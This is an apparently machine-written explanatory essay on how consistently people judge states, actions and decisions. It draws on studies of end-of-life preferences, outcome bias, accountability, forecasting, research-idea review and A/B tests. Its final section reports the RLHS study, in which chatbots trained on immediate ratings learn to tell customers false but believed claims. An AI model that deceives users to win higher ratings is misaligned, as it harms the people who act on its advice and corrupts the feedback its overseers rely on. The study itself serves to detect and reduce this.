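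*Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a US government summary, describes a 2001 study in which Lockhart, Ditto and colleagues asked 50 older people twice, 5 to 16 months apart, whether they would want to live or die in each of seven conditions, including coma, severe pain and blindness. For five of the seven conditions, about 30% of people changed their answer. For four of the most severe conditions, between a quarter and a third of those who first called the condition worse than death later called it better than death. Random variation alone would produce some of this shift, because people who start at "worse" can only switch to "better". But the change could still be fatal for someone whose living will records their first answer.

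Answers about treatments look steadier in some studies. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 85 people in Granada, Spain, said whether they would accept treatment in six situations involving illness. Eighteen months later, 86% had not changed their preferences. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, found that 12% of older Americans (700 of 5,646) changed what they reported asking for in their living wills within eight years. That figure may be low partly because people seldom revisit their living wills.

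Researchers interviewed 189 people aged 60 or over with advanced cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease at least every four months for up to two years. They asked whether the patients would accept a very burdensome treatment for a chance of avoiding death, and whether the patients would risk being left disabled to avoid it. Over the interviews, 35% became more willing to accept the burdensome treatment and then less willing, or the reverse. Willingness to risk disability shifted back and forth in the same way for 48% of patients when the disability was physical and 49% when it was cognitive.

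The answers changed more when they depended on how patients valued a later state than when they depended on what patients would have to go through. This is some evidence that described states are harder to judge consistently. But patients were deciding whether to accept treatment in both cases, so neither question was purely about a state. More patients may also have been nearly undecided when the prospect was disability, and the kidney studies suggest that this alone could produce the difference.

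### Whether changing health explains the changes

A patient who becomes seriously ill learns something about illness, which may give her good reason to revise what she said when she was well. If such learning explained most changes in judgment, the instability would be much less worrying.

Changes in health seem to explain only some of the changes in patients' preferences. In the study of 189 patients, those whose health varied were more likely to switch back and forth between preferences, but many in steady health did too. Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in preferences across the nine studies that looked for one. Murali and colleagues report six studies that found links with aspects of health, but the links differed. For example, patients with poor well-being were less likely to change their preferred place of death in one study and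 more likely to switch to an institution in another.

Murali and colleagues also describe changes linked to hopelessness, depression and distress, and to how well patients understood their prognosis. A patient who changes her mind after learning that her cancer is incurable has better information, while one who changes it during a week of despair may later wish nobody had recorded her new answer. A doctor who wants to follow the patient's considered wishes would need to know which has happened, and the change in her answer is not enough to tell.

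A group's judgments can look stable even while its members change their minds. Among 226 patients with the same three kinds of illness, the overall share willing to accept treatment at given odds changed little over two years, apart from a small decline in willingness to undergo burdensome treatment or risk severe cognitive disability. A town's support for the levee could likewise stay at 60% for a decade while many residents switched sides. That might be enough for a planner who needs only the total, but not for one who wants to learn what each resident values.

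### Why the figures can't be ranked

Set side by side, some of these results seem to show that people judge actions more consistently than states:

| What people judged | People | Time between answers | How much changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing one to save five (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | 288 | 6–8 days | 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint |
| Contested kidney choices (Boerstler and colleagues) | 52 | Up to ten sessions in two weeks | 12–14% of answers differed from the person's usual choice |
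| Life-sustaining treatment (*Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment*) | 85 | 18 months | 14% of people changed |
| Living in impaired health (Lockhart and colleagues) | 50 | 5–16 months | About 30% of people changed, for five of seven states |

But the last column mixes different measures. If someone departs from her usual choice of patient 13% of the time, at random, then any two of her answers will differ about 23% of the time (2 × 0.13 × 0.87), because either one could be the departure. By that measure, the kidney choices look considerably less stable than they do in the table. The time between answers also ranges from a few minutes to 18 months, and Lockhart and colleagues found that judgments changed more over longer gaps.

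The difficulty of a case probably matters most to whether people repeat their judgment. When nearly everyone gives the same answer both times, few people can have changed theirs, and much of the agreement would arise by chance. In a national survey of older Americans reported by Physician's Weekly, 92% of those who had refused life-prolonging treatment in a scenario involving severe disability in 2012 refused it again in 2018. Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals were generally more stable than requests for treatment.

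The same pattern appears when people rate the aims of their care. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of six aims up to three times over 24 weeks. Most consistently rated comfort and independence as important, and 86% gave stable ratings for each. They were divided about whether extending their lives was important, and only 61% gave stable ratings for that aim. Stability varied this much among questions that were all about aims, so a similar difference between a study of actions and a study of states can't be attributed to that distinction.

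Memory also makes people look more consistent than they are. Someone who remembers rating a levee 7 may repeat the number to avoid seeming fickle, even if she would now rate it 5. Changing the names in a dilemma or shuffling the features of two kidney patients makes this less likely, but a participant who sees the same pair up to 20 times in two weeks may well recognise it. A vivid account of 2060 would probably be easier to remember than "raise the levee by a metre", and judgments of it could seem more stable for that reason alone.

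We also have much less evidence about states than about actions. According to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of research on the last year of life, most studies covered preferences about specific treatments and only four assessed more general goals. Repeating willingness-to-pay surveys wouldn't fill this gap, because most of them also concern actions. Patients also judge the states of their own bodies, so the results may not apply to residents judging the state of a whole town.

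No published experiment seems to have directly compared how consistently people judge actions with how consistently they judge the futures those actions lead to. Such an experiment would need to randomly assign people to judge the same content either as a proposed action or as the state it leads to, then ask them again after the same interval and on the same scale. The study of 189 patients comes closest. Their judgments of actions were slightly more consistent, but nobody randomised the questions or checked that they were equally hard.

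## Judging decisions by their reasoning or by their results

A resident who rated the levee proposal an 8 in March might rate the same decision a 3 after a flood overtops the levee. The quality of the council's reasoning has not changed, but she now knows the outcome, which depended partly on the weather. Courts, managers and voters often judge decisions after the outcome is known. They can judge the reasoning, the result, or both, and which they choose affects the people they judge as well as the verdict.

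### The same operation, after success and after failure

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short accounts of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

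Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated the decision 0.70 points higher after a success. They rated it higher after a success in 44% of comparisons, higher after a failure in 9%, and the same in the rest. Each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered and repeated their first rating, so the design probably understated the bias.

The researchers asked the last eight students whether results ought to count in judging a decision. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still rated decisions higher when they succeeded. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had favoured the decisions that succeeded.

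Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, after registering their predictions. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat an answer they had given to another version.

| Who decided to operate | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Gap in standard deviations |
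|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are large by the usual standards of psychology, and together with the original study's results they are strong evidence that a decision's outcome affects how people rate it. But the replication used only one story. It also had no group that rated the decision without learning how it turned out, so it can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

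It also casts doubt on the idea that people are breaking their own rules. When asked whether the result should count, participants averaged more than 4 on a scale from 1 ("Definitely not") to 5 ("Definitely yes"). Only 44 people thought it shouldn't, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. Participants answered this question after giving their ratings, so some may have been defending them.

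Baron and Hershey found the same bias in decisions about money, where it is harder to justify. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and participants knew that a fair roulette wheel would decide the gamble. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, so even the result of a gamble he had declined affected their ratings.

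The bias can also lead people to trust a worse decision-maker who happened to be lucky. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a decision-making course to imagine that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. Half the cards in the ordinary deck were red, and the mix in the mystery deck was unknown. In one version, the classmate drew a black card from the mystery deck, switched to the ordinary deck and lost again. Switching was sensible, because the black card suggested that the mystery deck might contain few red ones. Even so, 12 participants became less willing to let this classmate choose for them again, and only 3 became more willing. In another version, the classmate won with the mystery deck, switched to the ordinary deck even though the first win favored staying, and won again. This time 13 participants became more willing and 1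 became less willing.

One possible cause of the bias is that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. Baron and Hershey had another group rate the importance of various arguments. The surgery's outcome shifted those ratings when a physician had chosen the surgery, but made no clear difference when a patient had. The bias appeared in both cases, so attention can be only part of the explanation.

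The participants had no trouble judging the outcomes themselves, since a death is plainly worse than a recovery, but they mistakenly let the outcome affect their ratings of the decision. People who rate a proposal before anyone carries it out can't make this mistake, because there is no result yet. People who rate an account of 2060 can also avoid it if they judge the town rather than the council that planned it. The danger arises when people rate an action after seeing what followed, as they do when AI developers collect hindsight ratings. Whoever chooses which results to show could then manipulate the ratings. For example, a planner could tell residents about a town where a higher levee held and leave out one where it failed, and the decision might look better even to people who already knew how often such levees fail.

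### When a result is good evidence

It is sometimes reasonable to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey point out that the result carries information if the decision-maker knew things that the evaluator doesn't. Suppose the council could have built a levee with a 1% chance of flooding each year or a cheaper one with a 2% chance. A resident can't find out which it chose, and thinks the two equally likely. Over ten years, the chance of at least one flood is 9.6% with the better levee and 18.3% with the cheaper one. If a flood comes, the probability that the council chose the better levee falls from 50% to

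9.6 / (9.6 + 18.3) = 34%

She is right to think less of the council. But if she has read the plans and knows that the council chose the better levee, the flood gives her no reason to criticise the choice. It might at most make her doubt the engineers' figure of 1%, which would matter for the next levee. A dry decade would be much weaker evidence than a flood, because it would raise the probability that the council chose the better levee only from 50% to about 53%.

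This reasoning may explain part of the bias in the medical cases, but it can't explain why people blame a man for losing at roulette. In both studies, the result affected people's judgments more when a physician had made the decision than when the patient had. A physician is more likely to know something that the story leaves out, so a reader might sensibly take a death as a sign that the physician had missed or ignored a warning.

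In *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), Lipshitz says that Hershey and Baron criticised research on judging decisions by their outcomes for failing to establish that doing so was a bias. Lipshitz replies that the way people use outcomes can be studied whether or not it is a mistake.

Results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead evaluators about what they knew. A planner that writes its own justification could make a careless proposal sound careful, and only the result would expose it. But evaluators who can trust what they have read should probably set the result aside. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which outcome bias shrank when people had to think about a decision-maker's intentions before giving a rating. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a bad result from the decision-maker's point of view. Both remedies require a record of what the decision-maker knew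 at the time.

### Comparing hospitals by treatment or by deaths

Even an evaluator who reasons without mistakes may learn little from results, because chance affects them so much. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, worked out how many patients it would take to tell a better hospital from a worse one. They imagined two hospitals that each admit 450 heart attack patients a year, with the same mix of patients. Trials had shown that four kinds of treatment, including aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, save lives. They estimated that 30% of patients would die if a hospital used none of these treatments, and about 14% if it used all of them in every suitable case.

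Hospital A uses none. Hospital B achieves 31% of the possible use, which lowers its death rate to 25%. An inspector can compare the hospitals by a process measure (how many patients receive the treatments) or by an outcome measure (how many die). With n patients at each hospital, the typical error in the difference between two rates is

√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n)

With 27 patients at each, that error is about 12 percentage points for deaths, so the real difference of 5 points couldn't be distinguished from chance. For treatment the error is about 9 points, well below the real difference of 31. The gap in deaths is smaller because most patients would have survived without treatment, and some die despite it.

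The table shows how much data an inspector would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, for three possible death rates at Hospital B.

| Hospital B's death rate | Comparing deaths | Comparing treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1 year | Less than 2 weeks (12 patients at each hospital) |
| 25% | 3 years (1,350 patients at each hospital) | About 3 weeks (27 patients at each hospital) |
| 29% | 73 years | 4 months |

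The number of patients needed to detect a difference in death rates grows so quickly because it rises with the inverse square of that difference. A difference of one percentage point is a fifth the size of a difference of five points, so detecting it takes about 25 times as many patients. A one-point difference still means one life saved for every 100 people admitted.

Mant and Hicks chose assumptions that favoured the comparison of deaths. In the trials of aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, only 11% of untreated patients died, which leaves far fewer lives to save than the assumed death rate of 30%. Real hospitals also treat different kinds of patients. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) lists case mix, data collection and chance as reasons why results may differ even when care is equally good.

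Process measures have a serious weakness too, since they cover only what somebody has thought to measure. Mant and Hicks acknowledge that counting deaths would reflect the skill of a cardiac arrest team, which counting treatments would miss. Process and outcome measures don't always agree. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates* covers 36 studies of whether hospitals with more deaths than expected give worse care, and reports conflicting findings. One study that checked case notes found fewer deaths at hospitals that followed good practice more closely, but another found no such link.

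An inspector can trust a count of aspirin doses only because trials have shown that aspirin saves lives, and nobody has run such trials on flood planning. Residents could judge the council's reasoning long before the next flood by checking whether it consulted the rainfall record and compared several options, but they would have to assume that those steps lead to better levees.

### Making people answer for their reasoning or their results

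Whether people are judged by their reasoning or by their results also affects how they behave. Under process accountability, they must answer for how they reached a decision, whatever came of it, while under outcome accountability they answer only for the result. AI developers make a similar choice when they decide whether to supervise each step of a model's reasoning or only its final answer.

Supporters of process accountability argue that punishing people for bad luck is unfair and rewarding them for good luck is wasteful. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that people soon learn to follow approved procedures for show, then use them as an excuse when things go wrong. Experiments on the two systems measure how well people perform when they expect to be judged, so they give only indirect evidence of how reliable the judges are. The experiments also use observed outcomes rather than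 descriptions of future ones.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) reviewed the laboratory research in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* and found that most of the evidence favours process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), for example, asked people to estimate the attitudes of others and say how confident they were. In one experiment, those who expected to explain their method were better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities came closer to how often they were right. In another, they were better at telling true answers from false ones. But their overall accuracy didn't improve, and they paid more attention to irrelevant information. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that outcome accountability gives people a reason to do well but no guidance on how to do it.

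The best system may depend on how the task works. In 2011, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga had people predict a product's popularity from its features. Researchers call such a task elemental if each feature adds a fixed amount to the answer, and configural if the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose a resident is learning to predict flood damage from the water's depth and how many hours it stays. If damage equals three times the depth, plus the number of hours, she can work out the effect of each separately. If damage equals depth multiplied by hours, each extra hour adds more damage where the water is deeper, and she may do better to remember similar floods than to look for a rule.

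Process accountability made people more accurate on the elemental tasks, where it helps to weigh each feature carefully. Patil and colleagues report that outcome accountability worked better on the configural tasks, but published accounts of the experiments differ on this, and the two kinds of accountability may have worked equally well.

Patil and colleagues also doubt that these experiments apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants had to defend their reasoning without knowing what the evaluator considered good reasoning. People in that position tend to think in a balanced way, because they have to prepare for any objection. Employees usually know which methods their boss likes and can follow them, even if the methods are poor. Participants who answered for their reasoning also typically expected a face-to-face interview, while some of those who answered for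 results were only offered a bonus. Expecting an interview may have made people feel that the researchers valued their views, and that alone could have led them to try harder.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

These laboratory tasks were short and gave people little chance to learn from their mistakes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a test that lasted ten months. They randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers, nearly all university graduates, to process accountability, outcome accountability or an equal mix of the two. The volunteers could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They gave probabilities, explained them and could revise them until the answer was known. Some worked alone and others in teams.

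Everyone first took a 90-minute course that had been shown to improve forecasts in earlier tournaments. It covered habits such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Forecasters in the outcome group knew that only their accuracy would count. Those in the process group received monthly scores out of 100. Half of each score was based on behaviour that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained readers, who rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the course.

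Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives a 75% chance to the answer that turns out to be right, and 25% to the only alternative, the score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

Lower scores are better, and someone who always gave both outcomes 50% would score 0.5. The table gives the score for each group's average forecast, followed by how often readers changed their own forecasts after seeing a member's explanation.

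| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Results and process | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

On a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who always gave the right answer a 63% chance would match the outcome group's score, and one who always gave it a 59% chance would match the process group's. This modest difference was less clear among individual forecasters than among the group averages. Individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group. Individuals in the outcome and process groups did equally well on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. This would be expected if people who were held accountable for results gradually learned from them.

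But the groups also differed in when they received feedback. The outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group received its scores monthly and saw its detailed accuracy scores only when the tournament ended. Chang and colleagues also accept that better guidelines or more specific feedback might have helped the process group. The tournament is good evidence that this version of outcome accountability did better than this version of process accountability, but weaker evidence about the two systems in general.

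In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the course's methods more often were more accurate. But the process group, which had the most reason to use them, was the least accurate. Perhaps a habit common among good forecasters becomes a less reliable sign of skill once people earn points for showing it.

The readers' reactions are rare evidence about evaluators. Readers were most likely to change their minds after reading explanations from the process group, although that group's own forecasts were the worst. When readers changed a forecast, they moved it in the right direction 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. The process group therefore spread more useful knowledge because it persuaded more people. A resident who found one planner's reasoning more convincing than another's couldn't conclude from that alone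 that the first planner's forecasts were better.

Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability. The unaccountable forecasters scored 0.411, while a similar group accountable for outcomes scored 0.282. This gap is much larger than the one between process and outcome accountability, but the researchers concede that the two groups were not well matched and that forecasters were not randomly assigned to the unaccountable group.

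### Combining the experiments

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments, including one result each from de Langhe's team and the tournament. They left out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's paper because it didn't report the figures they needed. The table gives the average difference in performance in standard deviations. A positive number means performance was better under process accountability than under outcome accountability.

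| Experiments | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | −0.09 | −0.21 to 0.03 |
| Three with simple tasks | 0.96 | 0.72 to 1.20 |
| Six with complex tasks | −0.48 | −0.62 to −0.33 |

Process accountability seemed to help with simple tasks and outcome accountability with complex ones, but neither did clearly better overall. Sharon and colleagues suggest that people have enough spare attention on a simple task to examine their own reasoning, but that doing so on a complex task may overload them.

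The individual experiments disagreed far more than chance would explain. A statistic called I² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies. It compares Q, a measure of the total variation, with the amount expected by chance, which is one less than the number of experiments:

I² = (180 − 8) / 180 = 96%

If complexity were the main reason for the disagreement, sorting the experiments by complexity should have lowered this figure sharply. It was still 84% among the simple tasks and 92% among the complex ones, so something else must matter a great deal.

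There are also errors in the published figures. Sharon and colleagues report 1,080 participants in total, but the group sizes in their table add up to 1,362. One experiment is listed with the same group sizes as the forecasting tournament, 207 and 215, which looks like a copying mistake. Another is listed with 80 people in the outcome group and none in the process group, although a comparison needs both. These may be only typing errors, but if the wrong group sizes were also used in the calculation, they would have distorted the averages, which give more weight to larger experiments.

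The sorting of tasks by complexity is also open to question. Two doctoral candidates in nursing scored each task. They gave inventing ideas for a new product the lowest possible score, and gave predicting a phone's popularity the same top score as forecasting world events. With only three experiments in the simple group, moving one of them could change the result considerably. The pattern is plausible, and the tournament fits it, but nine experiments this different from one another can't establish it.

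Planning a levee is surely complex, which on this evidence is a reason to judge the planner by results. But the forecasters could learn from results because dozens of their questions were settled within ten months. Big floods are too rare for a planner to learn from them in the same way, and rewarding the planner for each decade without a flood would mostly reward luck.

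## Rating proposals before and after they are carried out

The residents have to rate the levee before anyone builds it, and they may not learn for decades whether their ratings were any good. Researchers and companies also rate proposals in advance, but they often get results within months. Comparing their ratings with what the proposals achieved is a direct test of the validity of action judgments.

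### Research ideas before and after the experiments

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) builds on an earlier study in which experts rated proposals for research on language models. Other researchers had written some of the proposals, and a system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the rest. Each proposal described a new way of prompting a model, for example to make it less biased or better at maths, and was meant to take no more than three months to carry out. The experts gave the system's proposals higher scores.

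Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers carry out one proposal each. The researchers named the topics they preferred, and the team assigned each of them a random proposal on one of those topics without saying who had written it. The researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews.

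The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after the proposals were carried out, with the change in brackets. For effectiveness, the first reviewers had to predict whether the method would beat existing ones, while the later reviewers could look at the results.

| Measure | 19 ideas from people | 24 ideas from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 (−0.01) | 5.78 → 4.73 (−1.05) |
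| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 (+0.08) | 5.65 → 3.90 (−1.76) |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 (−0.05) | 6.00 → 4.13 (−1.88) |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 (−0.63) | 5.38 → 3.41 (−1.98) |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for people's ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas went from leading to trailing on every measure, but it is less certain that they were worse. If each idea counts once, chance could explain their lower final scores. The difference is clear on most measures only if all 181 reviews count as independent evidence, even though each paper usually had four or five reviews.

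The early scores were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would score best later. The correlation between early and late overall scores was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for people's. For excitement about the model's ideas it was −0.32, so ideas that excited the first reviewers more tended to excite the later ones less. With only 24 ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.32. A modest link is therefore possible, but a strong one is unlikely, at least for the model's ideas.

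The correlation may be weak partly because the benchmark, reviews of the finished papers, also consists of judgments. Reviewers disagree with one another, and noise in either set of scores lowers the correlation.

### What the first reviewers had missed

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject to find out what had changed. Reviewers who had seen only a proposal often assumed that it would work. One wrote that the success of an idea for reducing bias was "pretty hard to predict", then said it would deserve publication at any conference if the experiments went well. A reviewer who judges an idea this way ignores the chance of failure. If an idea has a 30% chance of producing a paper that scores 8 and a 70% chance of producing one that scores 3, its expected score is 4.5, but a reviewer who assumes success will give it an 8.

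Reviewers of the finished work nearly always considered the results. One gave a low score to an idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. These reviewers also complained about missing comparisons with established methods, heavy computing requirements and methods that were unlikely to work elsewhere. Reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked these problems, although a careful reader might have spotted some of them.

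The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment doesn't make an idea less original. The later reviewers may have recognised familiar methods once they saw them in detail, or they may have been disappointed by a paper and lowered all its scores together. Changes in the novelty score correlated at 0.81 with changes in the overall score, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

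The researchers who carried out the ideas made about three changes to each, whether a person or the model had written it. These changes concerned details such as the dataset or sample size, but for six of the model's ideas, the researchers replaced a planned evaluation by people with automatic scoring to save time and money. This might have weakened those ideas. In one case, the planned evaluation had been a major reason for the early excitement, and a later reviewer complained that it was missing. But when Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the average fall in the overall score for the model's ideas was 2.01, compared with 1.98 when they were included.

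It also does not seem that the model's ideas went to weaker researchers. The researchers who received them reported knowing their topics slightly better than the others did, and reviewers gave both groups nearly identical scores for code quality and for sticking to the original idea. Those working on the model's ideas did spend less time, 94 hours on average against 113, which might have hurt the results or might simply mean the ideas needed less work.

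A stricter second group of reviewers would have lowered the scores of both kinds of idea, so the smaller fall in the overall score for people's ideas may only reflect a tougher standard for finished papers. The extra fall for the model's ideas is much harder to explain that way, because the same reviewers judged both kinds without knowing which was which.

This is good evidence that experts can overrate one group of proposals relative to another, even in their own field and for work that takes only a few months. The study covered only prompting methods and used a model from 2024, so it provides little evidence about the ideas that newer models produce. Residents rating a proposed levee have less expertise than these reviewers and must predict much further ahead, but they may know their own town better than a reviewer knows an untested method.

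Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, report a smaller test of how well ideas can be judged from their text. They paired the version of each idea that its authors had carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the text rated the rewrite higher in 10 of 26 pairs, and letting the judge look up other papers didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites may really have been better.

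### Gym programmes and website changes

Experts have also struggled to predict which programmes will change people's behaviour. In 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues published an experiment on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. *Megastudies*, an article about experiments of this kind, describes how 30 scientists from 15 US universities worked in small teams to design 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise. The most successful programme offered small rewards for returning to the gym after a missed workout. It raised weekly visits by up to 27%, according to *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*. Impartial judges asked by Milkman's team for forecasts failed to predict which programmes would work best.

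One reason may be that experts rarely get feedback from side-by-side tests. Duckworth and Milkman (2022) point out in *A guide to megastudies* that most studies test a single idea, so researchers know surprisingly little about how different approaches compare. Even a perfect forecaster wouldn't have matched the measured ranking exactly, because each programme had only about 1,100 members on average, so chance would have changed the order of programmes with similar effects.

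Software companies get feedback much faster. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some users the current version of a page and others a new one, then compares what they do. Every idea tested came from a team that thought it was useful, but Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009) estimated in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* that about a third of the ideas improved the measure they were designed to improve. Another third made no clear difference, and the remaining third made it worse.

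Teams may run more tests when they are unsure about an idea, which would make the success rate look too low. But Kohavi and colleagues note that Amazon commonly tested every new feature and still had a success rate below 50%. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) later collected success rates from several organisations, the highest of which was 33%. They treat these as ballpark figures because organisations count successes differently.

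The team in charge of display advertising at MSN overrated its own proposal to add three offers to the home page, which it expected to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. During a 12-day test, the offers reduced both page views and the rate at which visitors clicked on links by 0.35%, and the lost clicks were worth more than the expected advertising revenue. The team had estimated the direct revenue from the offers but missed their small effect on everything else visitors did.

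A low success rate shows that people expect too much of their proposals, but they may still be able to rank them, because the ideas that teams rejected before testing may have been even worse. Kohavi and colleagues tested ranking more directly with two guessing contests. In one, 21 people tried to pick the most successful of six designs for a property-search box. Three got it right, about as many as random guessing would produce.

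In the other contest, more than 200 people judged whether version A had won, version B had won or there was no clear difference in each of eight past tests. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, slightly below the 2.7 expected from random guessing. The prize for six correct answers was a polo shirt. If 200 people had guessed at random, about four would have been expected to win one, but nobody did. However, the contest was meant to convince people that they were bad at predicting, so the organisers may have picked tests with surprising results.

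Measured results can be misleading too. In their 2022 paper, Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which a new web page seemed to raise the share of visitors who took the desired action by 337%. The claim depended on 3 of 82 visitors to the old page and 12 of 75 visitors to the new one. The probability that a statistically significant improvement is false is

απ / (απ + power × (1 − π))

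Here α is the chance that a change with no real effect passes the test as an improvement (0.025 in the researchers' calculation), π is the share of changes with no real effect, and power is the chance that a real improvement passes. If a third of changes work and the power is 80%, about 6% of apparent successes are false. The researchers put the power of the web page test at about 3%, which raises the share of false successes to 63%. Anyone who used that test's result to check people's predictions might well mark a correct prediction as wrong.

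### Showing raters simulated consequences

If people rate proposals badly because they have to guess the consequences, AI developers could show them the consequences before they rate. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and some might hurt people. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating the consequences instead, in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

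They consider someone who consults an AI system and then acts on what she has learned. Let s be the true state of the world when the conversation ends and z her state of mind. EU(s, z) is how well things will go for her on average, given that state and the choices she will make. In simplified form, the two values they compare are

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s, z)

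The two values differ only in their probabilities. In the foresight value, b is what she believes about the world after the conversation, so the AI system can raise the value by changing her beliefs. In the hindsight value, P comes from a separate model of the world, and the developers can withhold the conversation from that model. If they do, the system can raise the value only by leading her to make better choices.

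Their main test is a simulated shop. A customer needs a television with a very sharp "8K" screen but can't see the specifications, so she asks a chatbot. She scores 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys an unsuitable set. If she buys a suitable one, her score is the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price she paid. Paying $1,860 when the cheapest suitable set costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

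Suppose that none of the televisions has an 8K screen. An honest chatbot tells the customer so, she leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. A dishonest one tells her that the cheapest set is 8K, and she is 90% sure that this is true. Her foresight value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, but once she buys the set, the hindsight value is −1. The lie gets a higher rating than the truth if she rates the chatbot on what she expects when the conversation ends, but a lower one if she rates it after using the television. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards overly optimistic claims as long as customers believe them, even if no developer wants the chatbot to lie.

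To produce hindsight ratings, Liang and colleagues had a language model play the customer and decide what to buy. After the simulation revealed whether the purchase met the customer's needs, an evaluator, also a language model, judged which of two shops had given better service. To check the evaluator, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and its choice matched the majority's every time.

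In one experiment, a small chatbot trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true score averaged −0.71. The same kind of chatbot trained on hindsight ratings received a lower rating of 0.41, but the true score rose to 0.18. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true scores when the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses.

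The researchers then recruited 200 people online, gave each a product and a required feature, and let them talk to a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
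|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. Those ratings correlated with the true scores for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not significantly for the other one. Immediate ratings may therefore be a useful guide only when the adviser is honest.

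The differences are large, and the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, so this is strong evidence that hindsight training improved the advice in this task. But the participants were shopping for a feature the researchers had chosen, and the chatbots' replies had been generated in advance. Participants also learned the true facts of the scenario, whereas the method depends on simulated ones. Only a model judged simulated consequences, so the study can't show how well people judge them.

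The participants were also rating an interaction after seeing its outcome, which is very different from rating a description of a world decades away. One sentence can tell a buyer that a television lacks a feature, and she knows what that means for her. People rating a simulated town in 2060 would again face all the difficulties of judging a described future.

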